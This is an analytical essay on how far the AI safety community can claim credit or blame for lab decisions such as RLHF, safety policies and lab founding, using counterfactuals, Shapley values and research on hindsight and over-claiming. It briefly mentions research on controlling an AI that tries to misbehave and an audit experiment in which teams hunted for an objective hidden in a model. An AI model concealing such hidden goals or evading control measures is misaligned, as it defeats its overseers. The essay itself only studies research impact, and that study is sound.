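In October 2023, Christiano told Patel that RLHF "was going to happen at some point" and that his contribution was "mostly a case of acceleration". He seems right that it would have happened anyway, because so many people wanted chatbots that followed instructions that someone would have found the idea before 2026. A reasonable guess is that it would have arrived several months to two years later without him. Schulman's evidence favours the lower end of that range, and Habryka's point about missing pipelines favours the upper end. Labs might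 well have used repeated supervised training instead. The probability of necessity is therefore low for "labs now train chatbots on human preferences" and high for "OpenAI released ChatGPT as we know it in November 2022". People who disagree about RLHF can both be right if they have different outcomes in mind.

The lasting effect of a delay is also shorter than the delay itself. Christiano estimated that if AI development slowed by a year, the field would later make up half to two-thirds of it, because researchers would find the easy improvements faster. If RLHF sped up AI development by six weeks, two or three of those weeks might remain.

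### Using the same history for credit and blame

Habryka also complained that people had earlier defended RLHF research by saying that it would probably not happen without them, and were now saying that it would have happened anyway. Christiano answered that he had always expected somebody to do it, and that the benefit came from doing it earlier, so that research on harder problems could start. When another critic said that work others would have done anyway must be neutral, Christiano replied that the main effect of most science and engineering is to make things happen sooner.

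The reply is consistent, but it limits the benefit as well as the harm. If RLHF came only a year early, it gave safety research only a year's head start. Christiano admitted that much of this head start may have been wasted. He had expected the more advanced methods that build on RLHF to work on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. He could have let others do the basic work until models were large enough. He called this the most compelling argument against his impact.

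Christiano had some stake in the answer because he had helped invent RLHF. Patel (2026), in a second interview titled *Paul Christiano*, introduces him as the inventor of RLHF and says he recently joined OpenAI's board, which gives him a greater stake now. His estimates date from 2023, so the appointment can't have affected them.

### Would the market have produced interpretability research?

Many people in the community regard interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, as one of its clearest successes. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) apologised for having dismissed worries about AI after a 2015 conference of effective altruists. He had met Chris Olah there, then at Google, whom he credits with more or less founding the field. Olah later co-founded Anthropic.

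A sceptic replied to the post that AI companies would probably have done this research anyway, because customers don't want a black box. The first reply to him was that interpretability tools had been able to detect misalignment. The evidence was an experiment in which researchers hid an objective in a model and asked four teams to find it. Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, without that access, failed. This suggests that the access was useful, but as a third person pointed out, the sceptic had asked who would have developed such tools.

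A defender then gave a better answer, comparing how often other researchers had cited each company's recent interpretability papers with the company's score on a safety ranking. Anthropic and Google DeepMind came out ahead of OpenAI, and far ahead of everybody else. If customers were driving the research, we would expect companies that sell similar products to do similar amounts of it, and they don't. The evidence is still rough. The defender called the search dumb, Anthropic publishes many papers where it would miss them, and the comparison would be partly circular if the ranking gave credit for safety research. The pattern could also reflect the founders' earlier views, although if a company does interpretability research because Olah co-founded it, that is some evidence for the community's influence through hiring.

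The timing also supports the defenders. Olah was working on these questions years before any company had a chatbot to sell, so customers can't have been demanding explanations of one. But Google was paying his salary, which suggests that at least one company was willing to fund such work out of curiosity. The community most likely made the field start earlier and grow faster. It is much harder to say whether companies would have caught up by 2026, because commercial demand has kept rising.

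The sceptic made a similar argument about Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep an AI under control even if it is trying to misbehave. He thought any company that wanted a reliable product would do the same work. A defender thought a closer look would show that this work was fairly dependent on Redwood, but nobody checked whether any company had started on the problem before Redwood published, or whether its customers had asked for it.

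### A history without the safety community

Others wish the community had never reached the labs. henryaj replied to Matthews in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, subtitled "When the prophecy is wrong-making". A commenter on Matthews's post suggested that early safety advocates might have started the race sooner by getting the labs' future leaders obsessed with AI, introducing DeepMind's founders to people who could help them, and encouraging the founding of OpenAI.

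One writer has imagined a history in which Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never become worried about AI, and nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Researchers still invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because they need better machine translation. Cloud companies sell crude language models as dull office software, and hardly anyone uses human feedback, which is expensive. Around 2027, companies discover that larger models work much better and spend billions on training them with far better chips than existed in 2023. Progress is slower at first and then explosive, and few people have thought about safety.

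The writer concedes that none of this is evidence. It is most useful for exposing an assumption in the usual regret about the community's part in the AI race. People who feel that regret imagine the race without the community's contribution, but assume the community's contribution to safety would still exist. If nobody had worried about AI, the labs might have started later, but they might also have had no safety teams.

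The story changes too much to be a good estimate, though. Removing Yudkowsky doesn't remove Hinton and Russell, who could have become worried without him. The story also has the Dutch company ASML license its chip-making technology to Intel, Nvidia and others, which makes the late acceleration much easier and has little to do with AI safety. Each added step makes the whole story less likely, however natural it seems. If a story needs five such steps and each has a 70 percent chance given the earlier ones, the chance that all five happen is about 17 percent. Christiano's estimate also suggests a less dramatic ending. If the field caught up on half to two-thirds of a delay, a slower start would still leave us with some extra time.

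It is easier to consider a smaller change, in which Yudkowsky had not helped to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. They might have found another investor within a year, or met the same one through somebody else. If they had failed, Google could not have bought DeepMind, and Altman could not have pitched OpenAI to Musk in quite the way he did, as a chance for someone other than Google to develop advanced AI first. So the introduction could have mattered a great deal, but only if the founders had few other ways to raise money. The letters and memories of people who were investing in 2010 could help establish whether that was the case.

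### Comparing the labs

Comparing labs can still be useful if the comparison concerns a single practice whose adoption can be dated. Frontier safety policies are a good choice because their publication dates are easy to check. The table shows which developers had published one by the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, and which had by the end of February 2025, just after the deadline they accepted at the summit.

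| Developer | Earlier contact with the safety community | By Seoul | By end of February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Close since its founding | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Close | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Close | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Slight | No | Yes |
| xAI | Slight, except through Musk | No | Draft |
| Zhipu (China) | Slight | No | No |

At the time of Seoul, all three exposed labs had a policy and none of the three less exposed labs did. The formula therefore gives a probability of necessity of 1, which would mean that no lab could ever have adopted such a policy without the community. Nine months later, two of the less exposed labs had one too, if we count xAI's draft, and the probability falls to 0.33. The labs' past exposure was the same at both dates, so the comparison suggests that exposure affected when labs adopted these policies. It is much weaker evidence about whether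 they would have adopted them at all.

The classification is also debatable. Musk had been worrying about AI for years before he founded xAI in 2023, and Hassabis sent him Alexander's essay. If we count xAI as exposed, the later figure rises from 0.33 to 0.5. The less exposed developers were also influenced, because they had promised their policies at Seoul to governments that had taken up the idea partly from METR's circle and the early labs. This is the imitation problem again, so 0.33 may be too low.

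There are other reasons for the differences. Meta was giving away its models' weights, so a policy that restricted releases threatened its plans more. xAI was only about fourteen months old when the Seoul commitments were made. Zhipu answers to a different government, and most Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, had not signed the commitments. Exposure also hasn't kept these policies from changing. Anthropic, which had the closest ties of the six, dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026.

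### Rules for a disciplined counterfactual

The first step is to specify the outcome and the date, because the answers for RLHF and for safety policies both depended on them. The next step is to imagine the smallest change that would remove the influence. If the claim is about an essay, this means imagining that the essay was never written but that its author, her friends and their other essays still existed.

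The evaluator should next explain how the change would have reached the decision, and who or what would have filled the gap. Habryka and Christiano made progress when they discussed named people, models and sums of money. At least one step in the explanation should be checkable, as when Schulman's account provided a check on the claim that supervised training could have replaced RLHF.

Finally, an investigator should look for commercial and legal motives that would have remained without the outside influence. A company that wanted to sell a chatbot, for example, would still have wanted it to behave well. When OpenAI released its former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, it may have wanted to calm its staff and future recruits. An investigator should also ask whether its lawyers doubted that the agreements would hold up in court. Such a motive lowers the probability of necessity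 only if it was strong enough, and early enough, to produce the same decision.

For Anthropic's first RSP, the smallest useful counterfactual removes the company's conversations with METR and Christiano after 8 March 2023, by which time it had already announced the outline. The British government would still have asked for Anthropic's policies that autumn, and Anthropic would very probably have published something by 27 October, when the government released the companies' answers. That is about five weeks after it actually published the RSP. The promise to hold back would probably have survived, since the March outline contained it. The tests for whether a model could copy itself, on which METR and Christiano advised, would probably have been different or vaguer.

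By this estimate, METR's main effect after March was on the details. To find out whether it also led to the March plan, we would have to work out what would have happened without certain conversations in 2022 and early 2023, and we can't do that until somebody describes them publicly.

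## Dividing credit among several influences

Even a full account of those conversations could leave several people with a valid claim to the same decision. Suppose Anthropic's March plan depended on an outside adviser who supplied the outline, an advocate inside the company who argued for it, and a law that the leadership expected to face, and there would have been no plan if any one of these had been missing. The adviser, the advocate and the officials drafting the law could each truthfully say that the plan would not have happened without them. Giving each of them full credit would count the same plan three times. People also exaggerate their own part, but this overcounting can happen even when nobody does.

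### Counting the same success several times

Charities face this problem when they report their results. Joey (2018), in *Triple counting impact in EA*, compared the effective altruism movement to the World Health Organization in the 1990s, where separate groups each estimated the deaths from their own diseases. A staff member found that the groups' estimates for malaria, diarrhoea, tuberculosis and measles in one poor country added up to more than the total number of deaths there.

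In Joey's main example, four organisations each spend $500 on drawing the same person into the movement, and he then donates $1,000. Each reports that it raised two dollars for every dollar it spent, although together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. In the same way, a funder, a fellowship programme and a web forum could each count the same OpenAI researcher as their own success.

*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* argues that the individual claims are correct and that the mistake is adding them up. We find what the adviser achieved by comparing the real world with one in which only she is missing, and what all three contributors achieved together by comparing it with one in which all three are missing. The answer is one plan both times, and the separate answers don't have to sum to the joint one. This is right, but a donor who reads three annual reports will probably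 still add up the claims.

One person who replied to Joey wrote that 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, rarely claims more than 30% of the impact when somebody changes career, and usually assumes that it brought the change forward by six months to four years. Another, from the donor organisation Founders Pledge, had asked campaign groups how much credit they deserved for a policy change, but couldn't work out what answers like "40%" meant. He learned more by asking when the change would have happened without them.

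### Christiano's variance argument

Christiano's objection to Habryka's $10 billion estimate for ChatGPT was also about over-counting. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he listed other causes, such as the existence of OpenAI and the surprising effectiveness of transformers, and wrote that they all had to "add up to 100% of the variance in AI investment, not 100000%".

Christiano later corrected himself in Habryka's favour. The standard deviation measures how far investment typically strays from its average, and the variance is its square. When causes are independent, their variances add up to the total, but their effect sizes don't. Take a standard deviation of $100 billion, and 100 independent causes that each push investment up or down by $10 billion. In billions of dollars:

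100 × 10² = 10,000 = 100²

All 100 causes can therefore have an effect of $10 billion each, although those effects sum to $1,000 billion. In most years, many of the pushes up and down cancel out.

Habryka also used plain sums to get his 8 to 20 percent. If we treat his guesses about how much investment varies, $100 billion to $250 billion, as standard deviations and attribute half of the variance to products, a $10 billion effect accounts for only 0.3 to 2 percent of the variance due to products. His estimate for ChatGPT was easier to defend than either man had thought.

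The effects people can claim are still limited. With the same standard deviation of $100 billion, no more than 25 independent causes could each have a $20 billion effect, and no more than four could each have a $50 billion effect. The limit is tighter when causes tend to push in the same direction, as OpenAI's existence and ChatGPT's release surely did. If every pair of the 100 causes had a correlation of 0.1, each could have an effect of only about $3 billion.

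Another commenter pointed out that if neither of two co-founders would have started a company without the other, each one's effect is the whole company, so their separate effects add up to twice the company. The variance argument doesn't solve this, because it applies only when each cause adds its own amount regardless of the others. It also requires many outcomes to compare, and Anthropic announced its plan only once.

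### The Shapley value

In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide what a group has produced so that the shares always add up to the total. Contributors arrive one at a time, and each receives whatever value the group gains on that arrival. The Shapley value is a contributor's average gain over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

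Here n is the number of contributors, |S| is the number of members in a group S, and v(S) is what that group would have achieved on its own. The sum covers every group that leaves out contributor i. The second bracket is what i adds to S, and the fraction before it is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

The lab's decision is assigned a value of 1. An adviser, an advocate and an expected law can arrive in six different orders, and in each order one arrival completes the set of influences that the decision requires.

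| Order of arrival | Who completes the set if the decision needs all three | Who completes it if the decision needs the advocate and either of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser, advocate, law | Law | Advocate |
| Adviser, law, advocate | Advocate | Advocate |
| Advocate, adviser, law | Law | Adviser |
| Advocate, law, adviser | Adviser | Law |
| Law, adviser, advocate | Advocate | Advocate |
| Law, advocate, adviser | Adviser | Advocate |

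If the decision needs all three influences, each is the last to be added in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Each also has a counterfactual value of 1, because the decision would not have happened without it.

Now suppose the advocate could have won the argument with either the adviser's outline or the expected law. The Shapley value is 2/3 for the advocate and 1/6 each for the adviser and the law. Removing only the adviser or only the law would not have changed the outcome, because the other would have been enough, so each has a counterfactual value of zero. Their Shapley values are above zero because the advocate would have lost if both had been missing.

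Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, contributors who add the same amount to every group must get the same share, and anyone who never adds anything must get nothing. Finally, if two projects are treated as one, each contributor's share must be the sum of their shares in the two.

### Sempere's case for it

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommended the measure to people who work on the same problems and want to compare their impact. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so we would still have it if only one of them had. Counting only counterfactual impact would therefore credit neither of them, whereas the Shapley value gives each half the credit.

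The Shapley value divides blame in the same way. In another of Sempere's examples, ten people each copy GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and release it freely, and all the damage comes from the first release. The Shapley value assigns each of them a tenth of the responsibility, even though each can say that the other nine would have caused the damage anyway.

Sempere's strongest argument is that counterfactual credit can lead people to choose the worse option. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. One project costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good, while two smaller projects cost $1,000 each and do 10 units apiece. If they fund the large project together, each can claim all 15 units, because it would have failed if either had not donated. Each can claim only 10 units if they fund the small projects separately. Two donors who want the largest counterfactual impact will therefore choose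 the large project and do 15 units of good instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the large project and 10 each for the small ones, so donors who maximize Shapley value will choose the small projects.

The example comes from a commenter on *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*. The post's author replied that Alice would have the most counterfactual impact if she persuaded Bob to coordinate. The commenter agreed in theory but doubted that organisations calculate their impact so thoroughly.

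### Who counts as a contributor?

Shapley values depend on how we list the contributors. Sempere's example is an Indian state that vaccinates 30 percent of its ten million people, and a charity whose reminders raise that to 35 percent. If we count the government as one contributor, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations. If we count it as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity does the same work but its share drops to about 45,000.

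The same thing happens with a lab's decision. Suppose the outside adviser was two contributors, METR and Christiano, and the decision needed both of them as well as the advocate and the law. They get 1/3 of the credit if they are listed as one contributor, but 1/4 each, or half in total, if they are listed separately. In *Shapley Values II*, a more cautious follow-up, Sempere (2020) concedes that the method rewards groups for splitting up. Only the Shapley value meets the four conditions, so no rule can meet them all and also be unaffected by how people group themselves.

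The shares also depend on whether we count the expected law as a contributor or as part of the background. In the case where the advocate needed only one of the others, treating the law as background gives the advocate all the credit and reduces the adviser's share from 1/6 to zero. In the case where the decision needed all three, it raises the adviser's share from 1/3 to 1/2. There is also no neutral point at which to stop adding contributors. The follow-up includes a puzzle by Ozzie Gooen in which two people rescue drowning puppies, and a strict calculation would have to give some credit to the rescuers' parents and grandparents.

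A Shapley value doesn't depend on how much effort each person made, so it doesn't measure who deserves praise for hard work. Suppose Peter hears about a project that needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work, and telephones Anna, who provides all the money and labor. If the project wouldn't have happened without the call, Peter gets half the credit. Similarly, an outsider who mentions an idea over dinner could get as much credit as an employee who spends a year making it work. Some people will think that fair, since the idea was necessary.

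### Guessing what every group would have done

To calculate the shares, we also need to know what each possible group of contributors would have achieved. Three contributors form eight groups, counting the empty one, and ten form 1,024. Nobody has observed most of them, so we would have to say, for example, what Anthropic would have done with METR's advice and an expected law but no advocate, and with the advocate but no law.

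Even the simpler counterfactual measure takes a lot of guesswork. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) describes how the charity evaluator began estimating what other funders would have done without the charities it recommends. It estimated that a typical additional malaria-drug programme had about a 70 percent chance of going unfunded without one charity's money. For a bednet distribution without another charity's money, the chance was about 40 percent. GiveWell had records of distributions that a charity had considered and other funders had then paid for, whereas labs publish no such records. Even with these records, GiveWell warned that its figures involved more guesswork than most of its analysis.

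Sempere suggests averaging the shares across the possibilities, weighted by probability. If it is equally likely that Anthropic's plan needed all three contributors and that the advocate needed only one of the others, the adviser's expected Shapley value is the average of 1/3 and 1/6, or 1/4. Her expected counterfactual value is 1/2. Reporting the range as well as the average would show how much the result depends on the assumed probabilities.

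### Deciding what to do next

Someone deciding whether to act needs to know what her action would change. In a comment that Sempere quotes, Toby Ord supposed that Bob had already paid his $1,000 towards the large project. Alice can now complete it and add 15 units of good, or fund a small project and add 10. A simple use of the Shapley value would credit her with only 7.5 for the large project, so she would choose the small one and do 5 units less good. Ord suggested treating commitments already made as fixed and using Shapley values only for decisions still open.

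Sempere objected that this invites manipulation. If Bob knows that Alice will treat his commitment as fixed, he can commit early to his favourite charity and steer her money there. The objection is weaker when the earlier decision was not meant to influence anyone. For example, an adviser who learns that a law has already passed has no reason to pretend that the decision is still open.

Credit is harder to divide when everyone is still deciding what to do. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* argues that large funders are usually in this position, because others watch what they do and adjust. A commenter there offered an example that would fit three groups hoping to persuade the same lab. Each has an independent 50 percent chance of success, persuading the lab is worth 8 units however many succeed, and each attempt costs 2. The total expected gain after costs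 is 2 units if one or two groups try, but 1 if all three do.

Each group might assume that the other two will approach the lab. Its own attempt would then raise the chance of success from 75 to 87.5 percent, which is worth 1 unit but costs 2, so it does not try. If all three reason this way, nobody approaches the lab and the gain is zero. The Shapley value of taking part, after costs, is 1/3 for each group. If all three act because this share is positive, they gain 1 in total, when they could have gained 2. They would do better to agree that only one or two of them will approach the lab.

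The measures give different numbers because they answer different questions, as the adviser's figures show:

| Question | What to calculate | If the decision needed all three | If the advocate needed only one of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the lab have made the decision without her? | Counterfactual value | 1 | 0 |
| What did she and the law achieve together? | Counterfactual value of removing both at once | 1 | 1 |
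| What share of the credit or blame is hers? | Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Should she advise the lab if the advocate and the law are certain to be there? | What her advice would add, less its cost | 1 minus the cost | Minus the cost |
| How much of the variation between many decisions does such advice explain? | Share of the variance | No answer from one decision | No answer from one decision |

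A funder considering another grant for this kind of advice should judge it by what the new advice would add, even if the adviser's share of past credit was large. If laws now push labs the same way, more advice may add very little. But an adviser who deserves little credit for an earlier decision may be the only person who can supply what the next one needs.

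## Why communities misjudge their own impact

Funders who want to know what an adviser could add to the next decision usually start with a list of her past successes, which she usually wrote herself. Even if every item is true, the list won't include the pitches that labs turned down, the memos that nobody answered, or the colleagues who gave up and found other work. Relying on it leads to survivorship bias, the error of examining only the attempts that succeeded or left a record.

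### Forty ideas

Suppose a group pushes frontier labs to adopt 40 ideas over five years, and the labs adopt four. The group's annual reports describe all four, with dates and grateful quotations. Someone then lists 40 comparable ideas that nobody pushed, equally sensible and cheap to adopt, and finds that the labs adopted four of those too.

| | Ideas | Adopted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed by the group | 40 | 4 | 10% |
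| Pressed by nobody | 40 | 4 | 10% |

The group accurately lists four successes, but its measured effect is zero. Donors can't tell that anything is wrong from the annual reports, which include only one of the numbers in the table.

A measured effect of zero doesn't prove that the group had no effect. With so few ideas, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −13 to +13 percentage points, so the group may have caused as many as five extra adoptions or prevented as many as five. The ideas being compared may also not have been equally likely to be adopted in the first place. If the group chose ideas that labs were resisting, of which perhaps one in 40 would have been adopted without its help, it was responsible for about three of its four successes. If it chose ideas that labs already liked, four adoptions may be fewer than they would have made anyway.

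Survivorship bias also affects which groups are still around to give advice. Suppose 20 small groups each press five ideas, and every idea has a 10 percent chance of adoption regardless of what anyone does. The chance that at least one group will see two or more of its ideas adopted is 82 percent. That group will look unusually persuasive, so funders will support it and its staff will give talks on how to approach a lab. About 12 of the 20 groups will have had no ideas adopted, and most of those will probably close without writing down what they tried.

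### Choosing cases by their outcome

*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) showed that careful scholars make the same mistake. Political scientists trying to explain rapid economic growth had often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five had grown fast and kept their workers under tight control, so many concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. They had not checked whether slow-growing countries also repressed labour.

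Geddes scored labour repression in developing countries from 1 (free unions and frequent strikes) to 4 (illegal or wholly controlled unions, or severe violence against workers) and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Among the East Asian countries, differences in repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. Across the developing world they accounted for 7 percent, and more repressive countries tended to grow slightly more slowly. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones.

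The scholars who produced the East Asian result chose their cases by region, but because East Asia had unusually high growth, this had much the same effect as choosing by growth. Someone who studies outside influence at Anthropic because most of the stories come from there has probably made a similar mistake and chosen a case by its outcome. She may find that friendships with staff preceded every policy she examines, and never learn how many friendships at Meta or xAI led to nothing.

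Geddes did not claim to have shown that repression has no effect on growth, since other differences between countries could hide one. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article about selection bias in qualitative research, points out that scholars often get stuck because they first disagree about which cases belong in the comparison. The same disagreement would arise over the 40 ideas nobody pressed. If we drew them from everything anyone has posted on a forum, almost any group would look effective, because labs never hear of most of those ideas. A fairer comparison would use ideas that somebody at the lab had at least considered, but outsiders can seldom identify those.

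This problem affects claims about a single decision less. The news reports of May 2024 remain good evidence that publicity made OpenAI release its former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, however many other reports the company ignored. But the ignored reports should lower our starting odds the next time somebody credits a news story with changing a lab's decision.

### Why honest people over-claim

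John Lennon claimed about 70 percent of the lyrics of "Eleanor Rigby", while Paul McCartney put the split at 80–20 in his own favour, so their claims add up to about 150 percent. *Who's Really Doing the Work?* (Schroeder, 2017) uses this disagreement to introduce research on over-claiming, much of which suggests that people can over-claim without wanting to boast.

In 1979 Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked married couples how much each partner contributed to household activities such as shopping and child care. On average, the two partners' estimates added up to 103 percent. Partners also claimed too much responsibility for starting arguments and messing up the house, so a wish to look good doesn't explain the pattern. The most likely explanation is that people remember their own actions better than their partners'.

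A larger group gives each member more people to overlook. Schroeder, Eugene Caruso and Nicholas Epley tested this in four studies:

- **Co-authors.** They reanalysed a survey of people who had written psychology articles together. The claims added up to 205 percent for articles with three authors and 261 percent for those with six. These totals seem to come from scaling up the claims of first authors, who often do more than an equal share, so they probably exaggerate the bias.
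- **MBA study groups.** Claims in groups of eight or more averaged over 140 percent. Members claimed less if they had first listed the others' names, even without estimating what each had done, so they weren't just trimming their figures to make the total 100.
- **A handgrip contest.** At a Chicago museum, 339 visitors joined randomly assigned teams of three or six and squeezed a handgrip as often as they could in a minute. Claims averaged 104 percent in the small teams and 114 percent in the large ones. In large teams whose members judged only themselves, the figure was about 123 percent.
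- **Remembered groups.** The researchers asked 1,962 people online to recall a group they had belonged to. Those who recalled a large group and judged only themselves made claims that implied a total of nearly 236 percent.

The handgrip contest is the best evidence that group size itself causes over-claiming, because people were assigned to teams at random. The errors were also much smaller than for groups people recalled from memory. Claims in a six-person team added up to 123 percent, so each member claimed about 20 percent of the squeezes instead of 17. A counter in each handgrip recorded what people had done, whereas people recalling a committee had only their impressions. Someone who tried to influence a lab also has only impressions, and often doesn't know who else was trying.

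Schroeder also reports that people on the edge of a group add to the problem. Three people who did a task together claimed about 110 percent between them, but two people and their manager claimed about 120 percent. An outside adviser to a lab is rather like that manager, because she knows what she recommended but didn't see the months of work that followed.

These experiments apply only partly to the AI safety community. Every participant had contributed something, so the experiments didn't measure how often people claim influence when they had none. Participants also estimated what percentage they had contributed, and accurate percentages can't total more than 100, whereas several people can all be right that a decision depended on them. Academics and business students overestimated their contributions to their own professional work, so people in the safety community probably do too, but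 the size of their bias is unknown.

Many people in the community have read a good deal about cognitive biases, a subject LessWrong has taught since it began, but this may protect them less than they expect. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross found that people rated themselves as less biased than the average American, their classmates in a seminar, and fellow travellers at an airport.

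### How hindsight changes the past

Knowing how things turned out affects which early events seem important. Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) describes the classic experiments. Students read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some saw only the passage. The others also read a sentence that presented one outcome as the true one, whether or not it was.

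Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 percent. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, and in every one, people who had been told an outcome rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 points. Learning of an outcome roughly doubled the odds they gave it.

The outcome the students believed also affected how they judged the evidence. On a seven-point scale, they rated how relevant it was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Those who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.8, and those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it 4.1. Similarly, a conversation between two future founders at a party may look decisive once their company is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, though they might not remember the party if the company had failed.

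Hindsight can also make people underrate influence. If ChatGPT now seems inevitable, so does every step that led to it, and no one's advice appears to have mattered. People who say the community should have foreseen what it was starting may be judging 2015 by what they know now, and so may people who say it would all have happened anyway.

Psychologists have had mixed success repeating Fischhoff's work. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists three attempts. One from 2021, with 890 participants, found a fairly large difference of 0.6 standard deviations. The other two, from 2024 and 2025, failed. Fischhoff's figures are therefore a poor guide to how strong the bias would be in a professional community, whose members are judging their own lives instead of an obscure war. Their stake in the answer probably strengthens the bias, but they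 can also check their memories against years of dated forum posts.

Telling people to ignore what they know does little to help. *I knew it all along* describes a 1977 experiment in which Fischhoff warned participants about hindsight bias and told them to avoid it, but they showed it anyway.

### Impact reports and retrospectives

Organisations write impact reports partly to persuade donors, so they have little reason to dwell on failed pitches. Even an accurate figure can overstate impact. Suppose a fellowship reports that 30 of its 100 alumni now work at frontier labs. If 25 of the 100 applicants it narrowly rejected also work at frontier labs, the fellowship can take credit for about five of those careers. It already has the rejected applicants' names and could find out in a few days where most of them work.

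Funders have even better material, because their files include the applications they declined and the grants that achieved nothing. They lose this advantage if they publish only the highlights.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, illustrates how an organisation that has shut down describes its record. The university's philosophy faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, FHI said that leading AI labs and government agencies now work on topics that once barely survived at the margins of a philosophy department. That is true, and readers will naturally infer that FHI caused the change. It may have helped, but the labs' interest in AI risk also grew because their models became much more capable.

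*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is a long history of the institute (FHI) by Anders Sandberg, who had worked there. He warns at the start that it will be neither unbiased nor complete. He credits Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with helping to start a global conversation about AI, and FHI with seeding new organisations and fields. In a section on failures, he says that FHI neglected university politics, misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and reorganised itself badly as it grew. He also records that FHI moved away from the ethics of human enhancement around 2010, when the likely impact of that work began to look minor.

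These admissions mostly concern how FHI managed itself. Sandberg doesn't list the proposals that labs or governments heard from FHI and ignored, so readers can't calculate a success rate from the successes he lists. He estimates that FHI offered an extension to perhaps 30 percent of the people it hired. Those who left after one contract might remember its influence differently, and some may have spread its ideas further than the people who stayed.

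FHI is itself a survivor, having started with three years of funding and lasted nineteen. If it had closed in 2008, nobody would have written a history of more than 90 pages about it, though its early work might still have had some influence.

Outside authors have less to defend, but they can still repeat an institution's reputation. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* calls the institute influential and embattled, and its subtitle credits the institute with bringing us the concept of existential risk. But Bostrom had published a paper on existential risks in 2002, three years before the institute existed.

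### Did the community start the labs?

The largest claim anyone makes about the community's influence is that it helped to create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so hastened dangerous AI. Oliver Habryka made a well-known version of this claim in January 2023, when he and Ben Pace explained why their organisation, Lightcone, was closing its Berkeley office for people working on AI risk and related causes. They wrote to the office's users and later published the messages as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. Habryka wrote that the community had "played a pretty substantial role" in founding the three labs, and he felt that it had brought advanced AI considerably closer. He thought he would feel better about a world without the labs, though he was quite uncertain.

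Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (April 2023) quoted this passage to economics readers and praised the movements' influence as "truly remarkable". Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) turned the same idea into an accusation, describing people who warn of extinction as some of the AI industry's biggest champions.

When a repentant member, an admirer and a critic all say a group was powerful, their claims may come from the same source. Marginal Revolution's praise was a response to Habryka's own statement, so it adds no evidence about what happened. A critic's accusation adds evidence only if the critic has sources beyond the community's own confessions and boasts. Critics also have reasons to describe a powerful hidden network. They would have no story if the community had hardly mattered, and a powerful network gives readers somebody to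 blame and makes warnings about AI easier to dismiss as salesmanship.

The evidence that the community helped start a lab is strongest for Anthropic. Several of its founders already belonged to the community when they left OpenAI, and Jaan Tallinn, who also funds AI safety research, led its first large investment round. But these facts are mostly about the founders and their investors, so they are weak evidence that informal outside influence can start a company.

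Altman's post about Yudkowsky is the most direct testimony of influence on OpenAI, and much of the other evidence shows only contact. Sandberg mentions an influential AI conference in Puerto Rico in 2015, the year OpenAI began. The founders' worry about Google remains a rival explanation, and Scott Alexander's early objection shows that the community disagreed about the new lab.

According to Sandberg, Demis Hassabis spoke at an FHI conference in January 2011, where an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* circulated. DeepMind already existed, so the conference can't have caused its founding, though it may have affected what Hassabis did next. Yudkowsky's part in introducing the founders to their first funder is a better candidate for an influence on the founding.

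### Why self-blame can exaggerate

People who accuse themselves can be sincere and still be wrong, but they are easy to believe because they seem to have nothing to gain. Habryka gave up an office that he had spent a year and a half running, which is good evidence that he meant what he wrote about his regret. It doesn't show that he was right about the labs, just as an expensive celebration wouldn't show that a boast was true.

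In Ross and Sicoly's study, spouses overestimated their own share of responsibility for arguments as well as chores. The same memory bias could affect people looking back on the AI race, who remember their own conversations with founders but have no memory of the founders' conversations with other people. Self-blame can also be flattering, because someone who feels guilty for starting the AI race must believe she was important enough to start it.

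Another reason for caution is that *What just happened?* found very few discussions of the community's attitude to AI companies from before ChatGPT. It names Alexander's objection to OpenAI as one of the most notable. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the founding of OpenAI look much more important, which gave people good reason to re-examine the history. But it didn't change who had met whom in 2015, and the size of an outcome is not evidence about who caused it.

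Communities should apply the same standard of evidence to influence they regret and influence they are proud of. Anyone who accepts an introduction at a party as proof that the community caused DeepMind's founding has to accept equally thin evidence when a funder claims credit for a lab's safety team.

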